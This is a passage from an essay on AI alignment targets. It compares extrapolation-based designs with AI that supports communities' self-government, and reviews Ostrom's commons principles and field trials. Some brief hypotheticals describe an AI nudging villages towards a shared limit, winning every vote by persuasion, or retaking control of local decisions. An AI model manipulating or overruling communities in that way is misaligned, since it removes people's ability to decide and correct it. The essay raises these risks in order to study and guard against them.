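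*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning both AI and institutions with what people value. An AI that serves its company perfectly can still do harm if the company's aims are bad. In the paper's example, a user wants meaningful connection, but this becomes daily active users in the platform's metrics and quarterly revenue in the market. The paper attributes this loss of meaning partly to how institutions represent values. A preference ranking cannot distinguish a deep commitment from an addiction, and a written principle such as "be helpful" does not settle what help means for a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The paper proposes "thick" models, which record why a value matters to someone and how it relates to other values.

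In one existing method, moral graph elicitation, a language model first interviews participants. They considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Some began with slogans or Bible verses, but on reflection said they cared about things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm used these judgments to find the values that the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if the group had not judged their own value wisest.

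People may accept a procedure as fair in a study and still want to challenge it once it governs them. Edelman and colleagues would use such graphs to guide AI representatives that negotiate for citizens too quickly for polls to consult them. They criticise other systems for extrapolating from old preferences without accountability, but their own representatives would also extrapolate, from values instead of preferences. They say it is an open research question how such agents could stay democratically legitimate while acting too fast for humans to oversee in real time. So full-stack alignment partly relies on extrapolation. It still aims at what people value, and it judges institutions by how well they serve those values.

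### Following rules or helping people make them

These proposals differ most when a group's rules are bad. Suppose the farmers at the head of a canal always water first, and neighbours shout down anyone from the tail who complains. An AI that fits in with local norms would schedule the farmers at the head first and advise a newcomer at the tail to keep quiet.

In the talk *Alignment is social*, the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) explains why an AI needs to understand local norms. Hadfield describes a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that has appeared in its path. A human worker rewarded in the same way would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer, the law and the neighbours would disapprove of breaking it. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. A competent AI would work out what a community accepts by watching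 what people punish and which authorities they consult, rather than rely on a fixed list of norms. It would keep watching because norms can change quickly, as those on wearing masks did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hadfield's laboratory is testing whether AI agents learn a new group's rules better when their instructions draw attention to punishment.

This competence would have helped at Tanrwan, where the farmers' working rules differed from the official bylaws. But an AI that learned the working rules would also have learned any injustice in them. When an audience member asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield said that people should decide this through their own institutions, and that aligning an AI with institutions does not mean letting it take part in them. Another questioner feared that institutions would drift away from human interests once they no longer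 needed humans to run them. Hadfield agreed that corporations, which are also artificial legal persons, had already gained too much influence over politics.

An AI that strengthened the group's power to make rules would do more for the farmers at the tail. It could give every member the same record of who received water, explain how to put a proposal on the agenda, and pass complaints to the meeting anonymously. The farmers would still make the decisions, but this help would shift power, and those at the head of the canal would notice. If the AI needs their consent, they can refuse it, and if it acts without their consent, an outsider has changed the local balance of power. A workable compromise is to let the AI help any member do what the group's rules already permit, and to require a collective decision for anything more. That would help farmers at the tail where the rules are fair on paper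 but unfair in practice, but it would achieve very little where the rules themselves deny some farmers a voice.

A newer programme would start with the institutions. *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) describes an effort led by the economist Glen Weyl, in which 27 experts call for new institutions, norms and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. Its supporters point out that spending on AI now rivals that on building the railways, while spending on social adaptation is tiny. One of them, Galen Hines-Pierce, argues that the dominant technology of an era shapes its institutions, and that today's institutions have not caught up. That may be true of central banks and standards bodies, but Tanrwan's official society shows the risk of bringing a modern design to a village from outside.

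### A precise statement of the target

Drawing on these proposals, a builder could define the AI's target as supporting the ability of a group's members to make, enforce and change their own rules, provided that the group does not take that ability away from some of its members or from other groups.

On an irrigation canal, the AI would protect the conditions for collective choice. Every irrigator could see the rules and records, propose a change, object to one and help reverse a past decision. The members could also replace the AI or manage without it. The AI would leave them to decide how much water each farm gets, what counts as a fair share, and whether to make decisions by vote, consensus or drawing lots. It could warn that a planned schedule would dry out the lower fields, but it would not replace the schedule with a better one.

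Members will often disagree, and the AI's response should depend on what they disagree about. If they disagree about the schedule, the AI gives both sides the same forecasts and lets the association's procedure settle it. It does not break ties, and it keeps running the existing schedule until the members change it. If they disagree about whether a vote was valid or who was entitled to take part, the AI refers them to whatever council or court they already accept, and acts only on rules that nobody disputes. If a majority votes to exclude the tail farmers from all future meetings, the AI declines to carry out that decision, but it does not seize the gates or cancel the association's other rules.

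Keeping the old schedule by default during a dispute favours whoever benefits from it, so in a drought the head farmers could win by prolonging the dispute. The association can reduce this bias by agreeing in advance on an emergency rule, such as equal cuts for everyone.

Irreversible decisions are harder. If farmers vote to pump an aquifer dry, later members will have no aquifer to govern, so the vote seems to violate the target. But almost every decision narrows someone's future choices, and an AI free to block all such decisions would soon be governing the village. A narrower rule would let the AI refuse to help with plainly irreversible damage and alert any wider body with authority over the aquifer, but would not let it stop the farmers by force.

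An AI also needs more than a good target to be trustworthy. Tang distinguishes vertical alignment, which makes an AI loyal to the people it serves, from horizontal alignment, which keeps many loyal systems from making their users' conflicts worse. *Civic AI*, the project at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI behind Tang's proposals, offers its methods as an addition to existing alignment work. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* explains why both are necessary. An agent that shares the goals of the people it acts for can still fail them if they cannot see what it does or check its results. For example, farmers who cannot tell whether the AI summarised their complaints fairly have to trust that it is neutral.

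### Three villages with different limits

When communities want different rules, separate rules can satisfy them better than any single rule. Suppose three fishing villages on neighbouring bays want weekly harvest limits of 2, 5 and 11 tonnes, and each village's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the limit it wants and the limit it gets, so large departures matter much more than small ones. A single limit at the mean, 6 tonnes, gives a total dissatisfaction of 16 + 1 + 25 = 42, the lowest possible under one shared limit. With separate limits, the total is zero because each village gets the limit it wants.

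Now suppose that fishing in each bay also kills young fish that would have grown up in the other two. Each of the three villages harms the other two, so there are six spillovers, each of size s, measured on the same scale as the dissatisfaction. Assume that a single authority would prevent all of this harm and separate villages would prevent none of it. Separate rules then lead to a total harm of 6s, so they are better than the single rule only when 6s is less than 42, or s is less than 7.

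As a third option, each village can keep its own harvest limit while all three agree to close the nursery grounds in the breeding season. This joint rule costs c to negotiate and police, and it fails to prevent a share r of the harm.

| Arrangement | Cost of unwanted limits | Cost of spillovers | Cost of the joint rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One limit of 6 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Separate limits | 0 | 6s | 0 | 6s |
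| Separate limits and a joint closure | 0 | 6rs | c | 6rs + c |

If the closure costs 15 and leaves a fifth of the harm, the third option is the best of the three when s is between about 3.1 and 22.5. When s is 10, for example, separate limits cost 60, the single limit costs 42 and the third option costs 27. Below that range, the harm is too small to justify a joint rule. Above it, the remaining fifth is harmful enough that the villages would do better under one authority. Many centres of decision are therefore not always best, even though this example favours them by assuming that a single authority must impose a uniform limit.

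The calculation also involves several judgments that the numbers don't show. Adding the squares treats one village's discontent as comparable with another's. If plain distances were added instead, the best single limit would be 5 (a total of 9) rather than 6 (a total of 10), so the choice of scale partly determines the compromise. The figures of 2, 5 and 11 may be what the boat owners want rather than what the crews want. A limit of 11 could also empty the bay.

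A well-designed aggregating AI could make the same calculation and choose the third option. Aggregation does not require uniform rules, so an objection to uniformity alone does not refute it. An aggregating AI would adopt the closure because it has the lowest total, and would change the closure when its estimates changed. An AI that supports institutions would instead show the villages its estimate of s, help them negotiate and leave them free to reject the closure. If the villages made the wrong choice, young fish would die that the aggregating AI would have saved.

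### Two replies from defenders of extrapolation

A defender of CEV can say that the dispute is unnecessary, because humanity's extrapolated volition would choose self-government if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Yudkowsky allowed for this, so the two targets could lead to the same institutions. But an AI that could take back control of the bays when its prediction changed would only have decentralised their management. The villages would have real authority only if the AI gave up the power to overrule them, and it would then be up to them to correct any mistake in the original prediction.

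Self-governing peoples could choose to build CEV, so its supporters could ask for self-government first and then try to persuade everybody. But no existing body can consent for all of humanity, and requiring every community to agree would give each one a veto. CEV avoids this problem by not asking for consent. Its defenders see that as an advantage, since billions of people would otherwise have to wait for the last to agree, but it is also the strongest reason for those people to resist the project.

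The other reply, which is correct, is that favouring self-government is itself a value judgment. *Positive Alignment* concedes that no one can design AI from "a view from nowhere". It proposes anchoring AI to values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least do not rule them out, and acknowledges that some traditions rank liberty and pluralism below collective stability or the authority of institutions. Tang also starts from a commitment to democracy. Leibo and colleagues argue that supposedly neutral principles always carry assumptions from their designers' moral tradition, and that argument also applies to their own proposal for polycentric governance.

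The judgment still commits people to less than a complete ranking of outcomes would. It is compatible with strict or loose harvest limits, and with communal property or private plots. A religious community could choose to obey its elders in everything. Under the target stated above, an AI could support that choice as long as members were able to revisit it, but would refuse to help make it permanent. Some communities consider it essential that obedience be permanent, and the AI would be imposing a foreign value on them. Its builders should admit this, because if they claimed the AI was neutral, those communities would have no one to argue with about that value.

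### Self-government first, extrapolation later

Some people see strong institutions as a step toward an AI that works out what humanity wants. In the comments under Tang's talk, plex suggested a worldwide consultation on humanity's "north star", using Tang's methods to help people think through what superintelligence would make possible. The answers would help a later system understand human values. Similarly, in Goertzel and Pitt's plan, people form a blend through discussion before it shapes a powerful AI's goals. Treating institutions as a step also fits Arbital's advice to give the first advanced AI a limited task and leave CEV for the second.

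This sequence would give people some protection while the theory of extrapolation remained unfinished, and records of their actual decisions might show what they care about better than interviews would. But someone has to decide when the first stage ends. If the builders or the AI decide, the villages have authority only for as long as the builders or the AI allow it. The villages may never move on if the choice is theirs, and a supporter of self-government should accept that outcome.

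People learn what they want partly by living under rules and arguing about them, so extrapolating their wishes after a first stage of fifty years of self-government might give a different result from extrapolating them now. Yudkowsky might welcome this, since he wanted to know what people would want if they had grown up further together. But an AI whose builders were waiting for a coherent volition could start nudging the three villages towards the same limit, because agreement would make the second stage easier.

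Combining the targets by task is safer than combining them in sequence. A wider body could use near-universal agreement, such as the wish not to be killed, to set a few limits that apply everywhere, and leave harvests and water to local groups. Within a group, the AI could offer extrapolation as advice. It might show the survey of young fish to the village that wants a limit of 11, and predict that members would probably prefer 8 once they had seen it. They could then check the evidence, question the prediction and vote. The danger is that a sufficiently persuasive AI would win every vote and so in effect make the village's decisions, even though the village still held meetings. To guard against this, members could hear the evidence before the AI's prediction, and hold some votes without its advice to see whether they still decided for themselves.

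## Ostrom's eight design principles and the cases behind them

An AI can support self-government only where people are capable of it. When Elinor Ostrom wrote *Governing the Commons*, many experts thought that people who shared a resource could not govern it themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had made the best-known argument for this view in his 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons". He imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but suffers only part of the damage from overgrazing, which all the herders share. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the herds ruin the pasture.

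*Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of Ostrom's book, presents the argument as a game between two herders. Each can limit his herd to half of what the meadow can feed, or graze as many cows as he can sell at a profit. The table lists herder A's profit first, then herder B's.

| | B limits his herd | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| A limits his herd | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| A overgrazes | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

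A earns one unit more by overgrazing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both overgraze and earn nothing, although they could have earned 10 units each.

Hardin saw only two solutions to overgrazing, which he called socialism and private enterprise. Ostrom modelled state control as an authority that fines overgrazers 2 units. If the authority never makes a mistake, overgrazing while a neighbour limits his herd earns 9 instead of 11, and both herders limit their herds. But if it judges each herder correctly only 70 percent of the time, it sometimes fines herders who limited their herds and misses those who overgrazed. A herder whose neighbour limits his herd then earns an average of 9.4 by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze, and each loses an average of 1.4 after fines, which is worse than having no authority. With this fine, the authority must be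 right more than 75 percent of the time to prevent overgrazing.

The threshold depends on the size of the fine. A fine of 10 would stop the overgrazing even at 70 percent accuracy, but wrongful fines would cost each honest herder 3 units on average. An AI that monitored the meadow almost perfectly would avoid both problems, so poor information cannot be the only argument against central control.

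Private ownership would mean dividing the meadow in two. That works if grass grows evenly, but if rain falls on one half this year and the other half next year, one herder's animals may have nothing to eat. Fish and flowing water are even harder to divide.

Ostrom added a possibility that both camps had neglected, in which the herders negotiate their own limits and pay someone to enforce them. Either herder could refuse a contract he thought rested on bad information, so neither would have to accept a worse result than the original game gave him. An AI in this role would be an arbitrator the herders had hired, with no power to set the limits itself.

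Ostrom agreed that tragedies of the commons happen. In *Reformulating the commons*, a later paper, she accepted the standard theory where its assumptions hold and questioned only how widely they hold. Many real commons have the rules and members that Hardin's pasture lacked. Governments that overlooked this difference could cause the overuse they feared. Nepal nationalised its forests to protect them, and villagers who felt they had lost control of the trees began to overexploit them. In 1978 the government began encouraging the return of forest land to the villages.

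### From rules to principles

Ostrom and her colleagues worked from other researchers' case studies, which were scattered across a literature that eventually filled a bibliography of nearly 5,000 entries. They selected studies that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. Ostrom's main group of successes consisted of mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. She called them robust because their members had kept adapting the everyday rules through their own procedures.

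Ostrom first looked for specific rules that sustained resources everywhere but found none, according to Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) in *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*. In the Japanese villages, for example, households held the rights to the commons, while in Valencia water rights came with the land. She then looked for more general features that could explain why such different rules lasted, and arrived at eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, read the principles mainly as describing the conditions under which people can build and keep trust.

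Ostrom then compared the successes with weaker cases. Her final table has fourteen entries, of which she rated six robust, three fragile and five failures. The robust institutions had every principle that applied to them, and no failure had more than three. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because she had derived the principles from five of the six robust entries, so those five were bound to fit. Only the other nine tested the principles, and she rated all the entries herself. Later researchers have tested the principles on many more cases.

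### Membership, fit and a say in the rules

People have little reason to maintain a pasture if strangers can collect the benefit. Lasting institutions therefore have clear boundaries, so that everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it. In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, families own their gardens and grain plots but share the summer pastures. In 1483 the residents signed articles under which an outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pastures. Existing holders of land and water rights decided whether to admit him.

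A group also needs limits that fit local conditions, because members can overuse a resource even when its boundaries are clear. Under a Törbel regulation of 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to enforce because the villagers already had to count each family's cows to determine its share of the cheese.

Fit also means that what people take should match what they contribute. In Törbel, owners who sent more cows usually did more of the work of repairing paths and huts. Rules can vary a lot even between neighbouring districts. A farmer in Valencia waits his turn for water, then takes all he needs as long as he wastes none. In Murcia and Orihuela, where water is scarcer, each farmer has a fixed period instead. Alicante has had a dam since 1594, so its farmers know roughly how much water is stored and can buy hours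 of it at auction. Under a single code, the four districts would have lost these advantages.

Rules are more likely to fit local conditions if most of the people they affect can help change them. The fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, had been fighting over the best spots when members of their cooperative began experimenting with ways to assign them in the early 1970s. The current system took more than a decade to develop. Each September, the licensed fishers draw lots for named sites, which are far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day until May, because the fish migrate in one direction and then return. This gives each boat an equal chance at the good sites over the season. Ostrom doubted that officials could have mapped these sites without sending staff to fish there for years.

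### Watching, punishing and settling disputes

A farmer who has agreed to a rule for sharing water may find it hard to keep when one night's stolen water might save the crop. In Ostrom's robust cases, the users did much of the watching for theft themselves, and any guards answered to them. Theorists had predicted that nobody would bother to catch thieves, since the person who keeps watch does the work and everyone shares the benefit.

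She explained this with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued that people pay taxes willingly if they believe that others pay too and that the authorities punish those who don't. Similarly, a farmer will follow the water rules as long as he is confident that others do too. Watching his neighbours gives him that confidence, so he benefits even when he catches nobody. Good rules also make monitoring easy. In Alanya, a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early in the morning, so anyone else who tries to use it will meet the person with the most reason to object.

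Penalties in these institutions start small and rise with repetition and seriousness. The best records come from Castellón, which had an irrigation system much like Valencia's. Its guards and farmers brought cases that led to 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, compared with about 200 recorded thefts. That is a rate of 0.8 percent, and it would be only 3.2 percent if the guards had missed three of every four thefts. The authorities could have imposed heavy fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies at most.

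Ostrom thought a small fine was enough to remind an ordinary offender of the rule and to show everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy fine on a normally honest farmer in a desperate week would cause resentment and might make him less willing to cooperate. The Castellón records are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The guards alone imposed nearly one fine a day, so frequent detection may have done more than lenient punishment to keep theft low.

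Leniency also helps when the rule itself is flawed. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard patrolling the closed commons once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises. They believed the headman had set the opening day too late to save their crops. The village made them donate to the local school instead of paying the usual fine in sake. Japanese villages could ostracise or even banish people for persistent or serious offences.

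Even honest people disagree about what a rule requires. If each household must send one person for a day's work on the canal, a family might send a ten-year-old, or claim that clearing the stretch beside its own field should count. Without a quick and cheap way to settle such questions, people who send their strongest workers will feel cheated and start sending children too. Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral's Apostles' Door. The elected heads of the canals question the parties in public, without lawyers, and decide at once. The head of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

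### Recognition from above and nested bodies

A group can do all this well and still lose control if a government refuses to accept its right to organise. Port Lameron Harbour, in Nova Scotia, had 99 fishers who divided their waters into zones for different kinds of gear and warned off intruders over citizens' band radio. Canadian officials treated the whole coast as open to anyone and began licensing its fishers. Fishers who expected limits to follow took out licences for gear they did not use. Officials froze the number of herring licences without warning, before some fishers in Port Lameron had applied for one to net bait. The officials gave way after protests along the coast, but Ostrom rated the local system fragile because it had no legal standing.

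Larger systems also need nested enterprises, Ostrom's term for smaller bodies that handle their own affairs within wider ones. On the Bacarra-Vintar River in the Philippines, nine irrigation societies share a brush dam 100 metres long, which floods can destroy three or four times in a year. Each society runs its own finances and distributes water among its own members. A board of the societies' heads decides when to rebuild the dam. The five largest societies each supply a work team, and the four smallest combine into two more. Each of the seven teams builds its own section in view of the others. The average member owed about 39 days of unpaid work in 1980, and attendance was about 94 percent.

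### How Mawelle lost control of its nets

Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, shows how a group can enforce good rules and still fail. Its fishers used beach nets half a mile long, each owned in eight shares. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers launched them in a fixed order that gave every net a dawn turn on each side of the bay. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years Paul Alexander studied it, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

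The order of turns did not limit the number of nets. With 20 nets, a man who owned one share received 1/160 of the annual catch. If his two sons divided the share, each would get 1/320. If one of them instead joined in building a new net, each would have a full share, or 1/168, and the other owners would bear most of the loss. This was the incentive Hardin described, and it grew stronger when a new road and an ice factory raised the price of fish.

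A 1933 law capped the nets at the 32 then in use, but officials did not enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. Many villagers petitioned for a limit, and an official agreed to one in 1946, but in the 1960s well-connected newcomers persuaded politicians to let them register 24 more. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out. Twice, when net 84's turn came, its owners launched net 1 instead, which restarted the order before any of the new nets could go. The third time, in 1966, the newcomers launched net 85 alongside net 1, the crews fought at sea, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. In 1971 the average net went out only seven times.

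Ostrom's ratings make it possible to compare Mawelle with three of the other cases:

| Principle | Valencia | Alanya | Port Lameron | Mawelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A say in changing the rules | Yes | Weak | Weak | No |
| Accountable monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
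| Cheap conflict resolution | Yes | Weak | Yes | No |
| Recognised right to organise | Yes | Weak | No | No |
| Nested enterprises | Yes | Not relevant | No | No |
| Ostrom's verdict | Robust | Fragile | Fragile | Failure |

Ostrom credits Mawelle only with monitoring and rules that fit local conditions, and leaves out the sanctions. Either way, better monitoring, even with AI, would not have saved the fishery. Its members could already see what was happening, but they had no power to close the group and no forum in which to make a new rule binding. Alanya is also vulnerable because its lottery is open to every licensed fisher. Ostrom warned that it could fail as Mawelle did if many more people wanted to fish there.

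### Lasting, efficient and fair

Ostrom described her list as "quite speculative" and declined to claim that every principle was necessary. In a 2009 paper, Cox and colleagues complain that some scholars have nonetheless treated it as a blueprint for users and managers to follow. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* now describes the principles as "best practices", which may encourage that reading. The principles state only that a grazing limit should suit the pasture and that the herders should be able to change it, whereas a blueprint would specify how many cows each family may graze.

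The robust cases also shared advantages that are not among the eight principles. Their populations were stable, their members did not differ greatly in wealth or ethnicity, and families expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. In the failed Turkish fishery at Bodrum, by contrast, six groups with different interests competed for the same fish. From these cases alone, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the institutions and how much from their members. The cases were also fairly small, the largest having about 15,000 users, and each lay within a single country.

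Survival also doesn't show that an institution makes the best use of its resource. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson compared how well farmers in the Spanish systems used their inputs, leaving aside the costs of water and administration. Alicante ranked highest and Valencia lowest, though both had survived for centuries. Robert Siy found that the societies on the Bacarra-Vintar could have grown more by sending extra water downstream, without hurting farms upstream. But the upstream societies would have had to accept new shares of the work, and the bargaining might have weakened the federation. When he asked members about their main irrigation problems, none complained about how they divided the water.

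That satisfaction is some evidence of fairness in the Philippines, but an institution can last without being fair. In Alicante, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the general assembly, and 63 percent of the farms there were smaller than one hectare. So unless they held several plots, most farmers had no vote in the body that approved their taxes. Ostrom still rated Alicante as meeting the principle that most of those affected can help change the rules, and an AI that used her ratings as a checklist would have found nothing there to correct.

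## How well field studies and trials support the principles

Twenty years after Ostrom published her principles, Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies of communities that managed forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Much of the criticism came from nine studies that argued mainly in the abstract, which averaged 2.33. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles averaged 3.97, slightly more than the 60 that explicitly evaluated them, so any tendency of researchers to find the principles because they were looking for them does not explain the result.

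### Seventy-seven cases, one principle at a time

To learn which principles mattered, Cox and colleagues examined 77 cases that the studies described in detail. For each case they recorded which principles were present and whether the group had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed. They divided three of the principles in two. For boundaries, they separated clear boundaries around the users from clear boundaries around the resource. For rules, they separated whether the rules suited local conditions from whether what people took matched what they contributed. For monitoring, they separated whether a group had monitors from whether those monitors answered to the users.

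The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each condition. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means the condition was present in every success and absent from every failure.

| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
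| Clear boundary around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| A say in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
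| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

The correlations are calculated from the paper's published counts. The figures the paper prints for two conditions, matching benefits (0.63) and local fit (0.74), do not match those counts. Every relationship is positive, and all but the one for nested enterprises are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. However, some rows rest on very little data. For example, only five cases lacked rules that fit local conditions.

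Ten groups failed even though they had monitors, but only one of them is known to have had monitors who answered to the users. Gautam and Shivakoti studied two forests in Nepal that differed in this respect. At Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid and supervised two guards. At Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, and by the end of the study people were taking too much timber. But the municipality at Dhulikhel had also banned all harvesting, even of the leaf litter that villagers traditionally used for animal bedding. Dhulikhel therefore lacked both accountable guards and suitable rules, and the case cannot show which of these problems caused the damage.

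In many cases it is hard to separate the effects of the principles, because good institutions tend to have several of them at once. Cox and colleagues could not do so statistically, since most case studies lacked information on some of the principles. They instead analysed each principle on its own, using the cases that mentioned it. In the 2009 version of their review, they had suggested that one principle might work only when another is present, and Baggio and colleagues took up this idea in a 2016 paper on how the principles combine. If the principles depend on one another, a designer cannot treat the table as a list of separate improvements to adopt from the top down.

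The ranking also depends on how researchers define success. The 2009 version covered 112 studies and used each author's own measure of success. Low-cost conflict resolution had the best record, with 44 cases in favour and 2 against. The 2010 version used fewer cases and a stricter definition based on long-term environmental management, and the principle's record changed to 32 in favour and 10 against. Accountable monitors and matching benefits did well in both versions, while recognition and nesting did comparatively badly in both. The results at the top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

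### Cooperation may come before the rules

Even a perfect correlation would not prove that the principles cause success. Suppose that 100 villages each have a shared pasture, and that in 50 of them people already trust one another. Whatever their rules, 80 percent of the trusting villages manage their pasture well, compared with 20 percent of the others. Residents make the rules together in 45 of the trusting villages, but in only 5 of the others.

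Of the 50 villages that make rules together, 37 succeed (36 trusting villages and one other), or 74 percent. Of the 50 that do not, 13 succeed (4 trusting villages and 9 others), or 26 percent. The rates differ even though making rules together has no effect in this example. In the real cases, the success rates are 74 percent with a say in changing the rules and 27 percent without one. Trust alone could produce a difference as large as the one researchers found, though the example does not prove that trust explains the real cases.

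Singleton and Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups could satisfy the principles when other groups could not because they were communities whose members were vulnerable to one another. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) attributed success in Ethiopian forest groups to members who did their share as long as others did theirs (conditional cooperation) and to members' willingness to take on the work of monitoring. If groups differ in how many such members they have, copying a successful group's monitoring scheme elsewhere may not produce the same result.

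Communities can also adopt a practice because their resource is already degraded, and this may make a helpful practice look harmful. In Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, Agrawal and Yadama found that forests were in better condition where communities had hired a guard for more months of the year. But when Agrawal and Chhatre compared 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in poor condition.

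How researchers collect and code cases adds further uncertainty. The author of a case study usually knows whether a group succeeded before judging whether its boundaries were clear or its penalties graduated. In Maharashtra, India, three communities all had graduated penalties for breaking forest rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. If a researcher counts penalties as present only where they worked, the principle will predict success partly by definition. When Cox and colleagues disagreed with a case study's author, they kept the author's judgment, which reduced their own influence on the coding but preserved any bias the author had.

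The sample also favours groups that organised in the first place. It includes failures, which make up 30 of the 63 cases with information about user boundaries, but a failed institution leaves evidence to study, whereas people who never agreed on any rules may leave none. The principles therefore describe what separates groups that succeeded from groups that tried and failed. They are less useful for predicting whether a group that has never governed anything could begin, which a designer would need to know before offering it an AI.

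Conditions outside the group also matter. When Bardhan compared 48 irrigation systems in south India, farmers cooperated more where there was a guard and less where they were closely connected to towns and markets. One likely reason is that people who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose if the canal fails. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete for this reason, and recommended treating them as conditions that make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

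### Monitoring trials in six countries

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the kind of group that would choose it. If researchers randomly choose which communities receive a monitoring programme, trusting and distrustful communities should be about equally common in the groups with and without it. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) combined six such trials in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others.

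The communities included villages that drew on groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, urban neighbourhoods beside polluted water in China, and forest communities in Liberia, Peru and Uganda. In each country, residents were trained and paid to monitor the resource for at least a year and report their findings to their neighbours. The researchers used physical measures of the results where they could, such as the electricity used by well pumps, the concentration of pollutants or the loss of tree cover.

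Slough and colleagues found that monitoring reduced use of the resource and increased people's satisfaction and knowledge, all "by modest amounts". Purohit reports in a brief for EGAP, the research network behind the trials, that the benefits were largest where overuse was worst. But monitoring did not consistently make people more willing to protect the resource or more disapproving of those who damaged it. These attitudes became stronger in Liberia and weaker in Peru, which the researchers attributed to differences in existing institutions.

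Outsiders could usually get monitoring started. In five of the six countries, at least 80 percent of the communities monitored in every quarter of the year. Brazil was the exception, even though the programme there supplied water-level sensors. The sensors did not work in every community, and the organisations running the programme had a weaker local presence. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* also reports that communities were less likely to take part when their leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. An AI that depends on villagers to install a sensor and act on its readings would face the same obstacle, especially in the communities that most need help.

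The averages also hide differences between countries. *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management* (Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues, 2023) reports that monitoring reduced forest loss in Peru but had no detectable effect on deforestation in Liberia or Uganda. In Peru, the main threat came from outsiders, and satellite alerts showed patrols where trees were disappearing. In Liberia and Uganda, the residents themselves were cutting too much. Monitoring may be easier to introduce against outsiders because it requires no new agreement among neighbours, but three countries are too few to confirm this explanation.

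### Why monitoring moved the cutting in Uganda

The Ugandan trial is especially useful because it came close to testing community monitoring separately from Ostrom's other principles. Earlier comparisons, including one by Gibson, Williams and Ostrom in 2005, had linked local enforcement to better forests. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, studied 110 villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. Most of the other principles already applied there at least in part, including clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and procedures for settling conflicts. Most villages also had regular patrols, but outsiders ran them, and residents volunteered as monitors in only 8 percent of villages.

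In 60 of the villages, six residents learned to record cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal-making along paths into the forest. They were paid to do this every month for a year, and presented the results on a poster at a village meeting. In villages with this programme, 74 percent of households said that somebody measured the forest, compared with 28 percent elsewhere, and attendance at forest meetings rose from 37 to 49 percent.

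Yet people used the forest about as much as before. The estimated change was less than a tenth of a standard deviation and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Satellite images suggested that monitoring saved about 450 square metres of forest per village along the monitored paths, though this result was fragile. In nearby forest that the monitors rarely or never visited, each village with the programme lost about 12,600 square metres more than villages without it.

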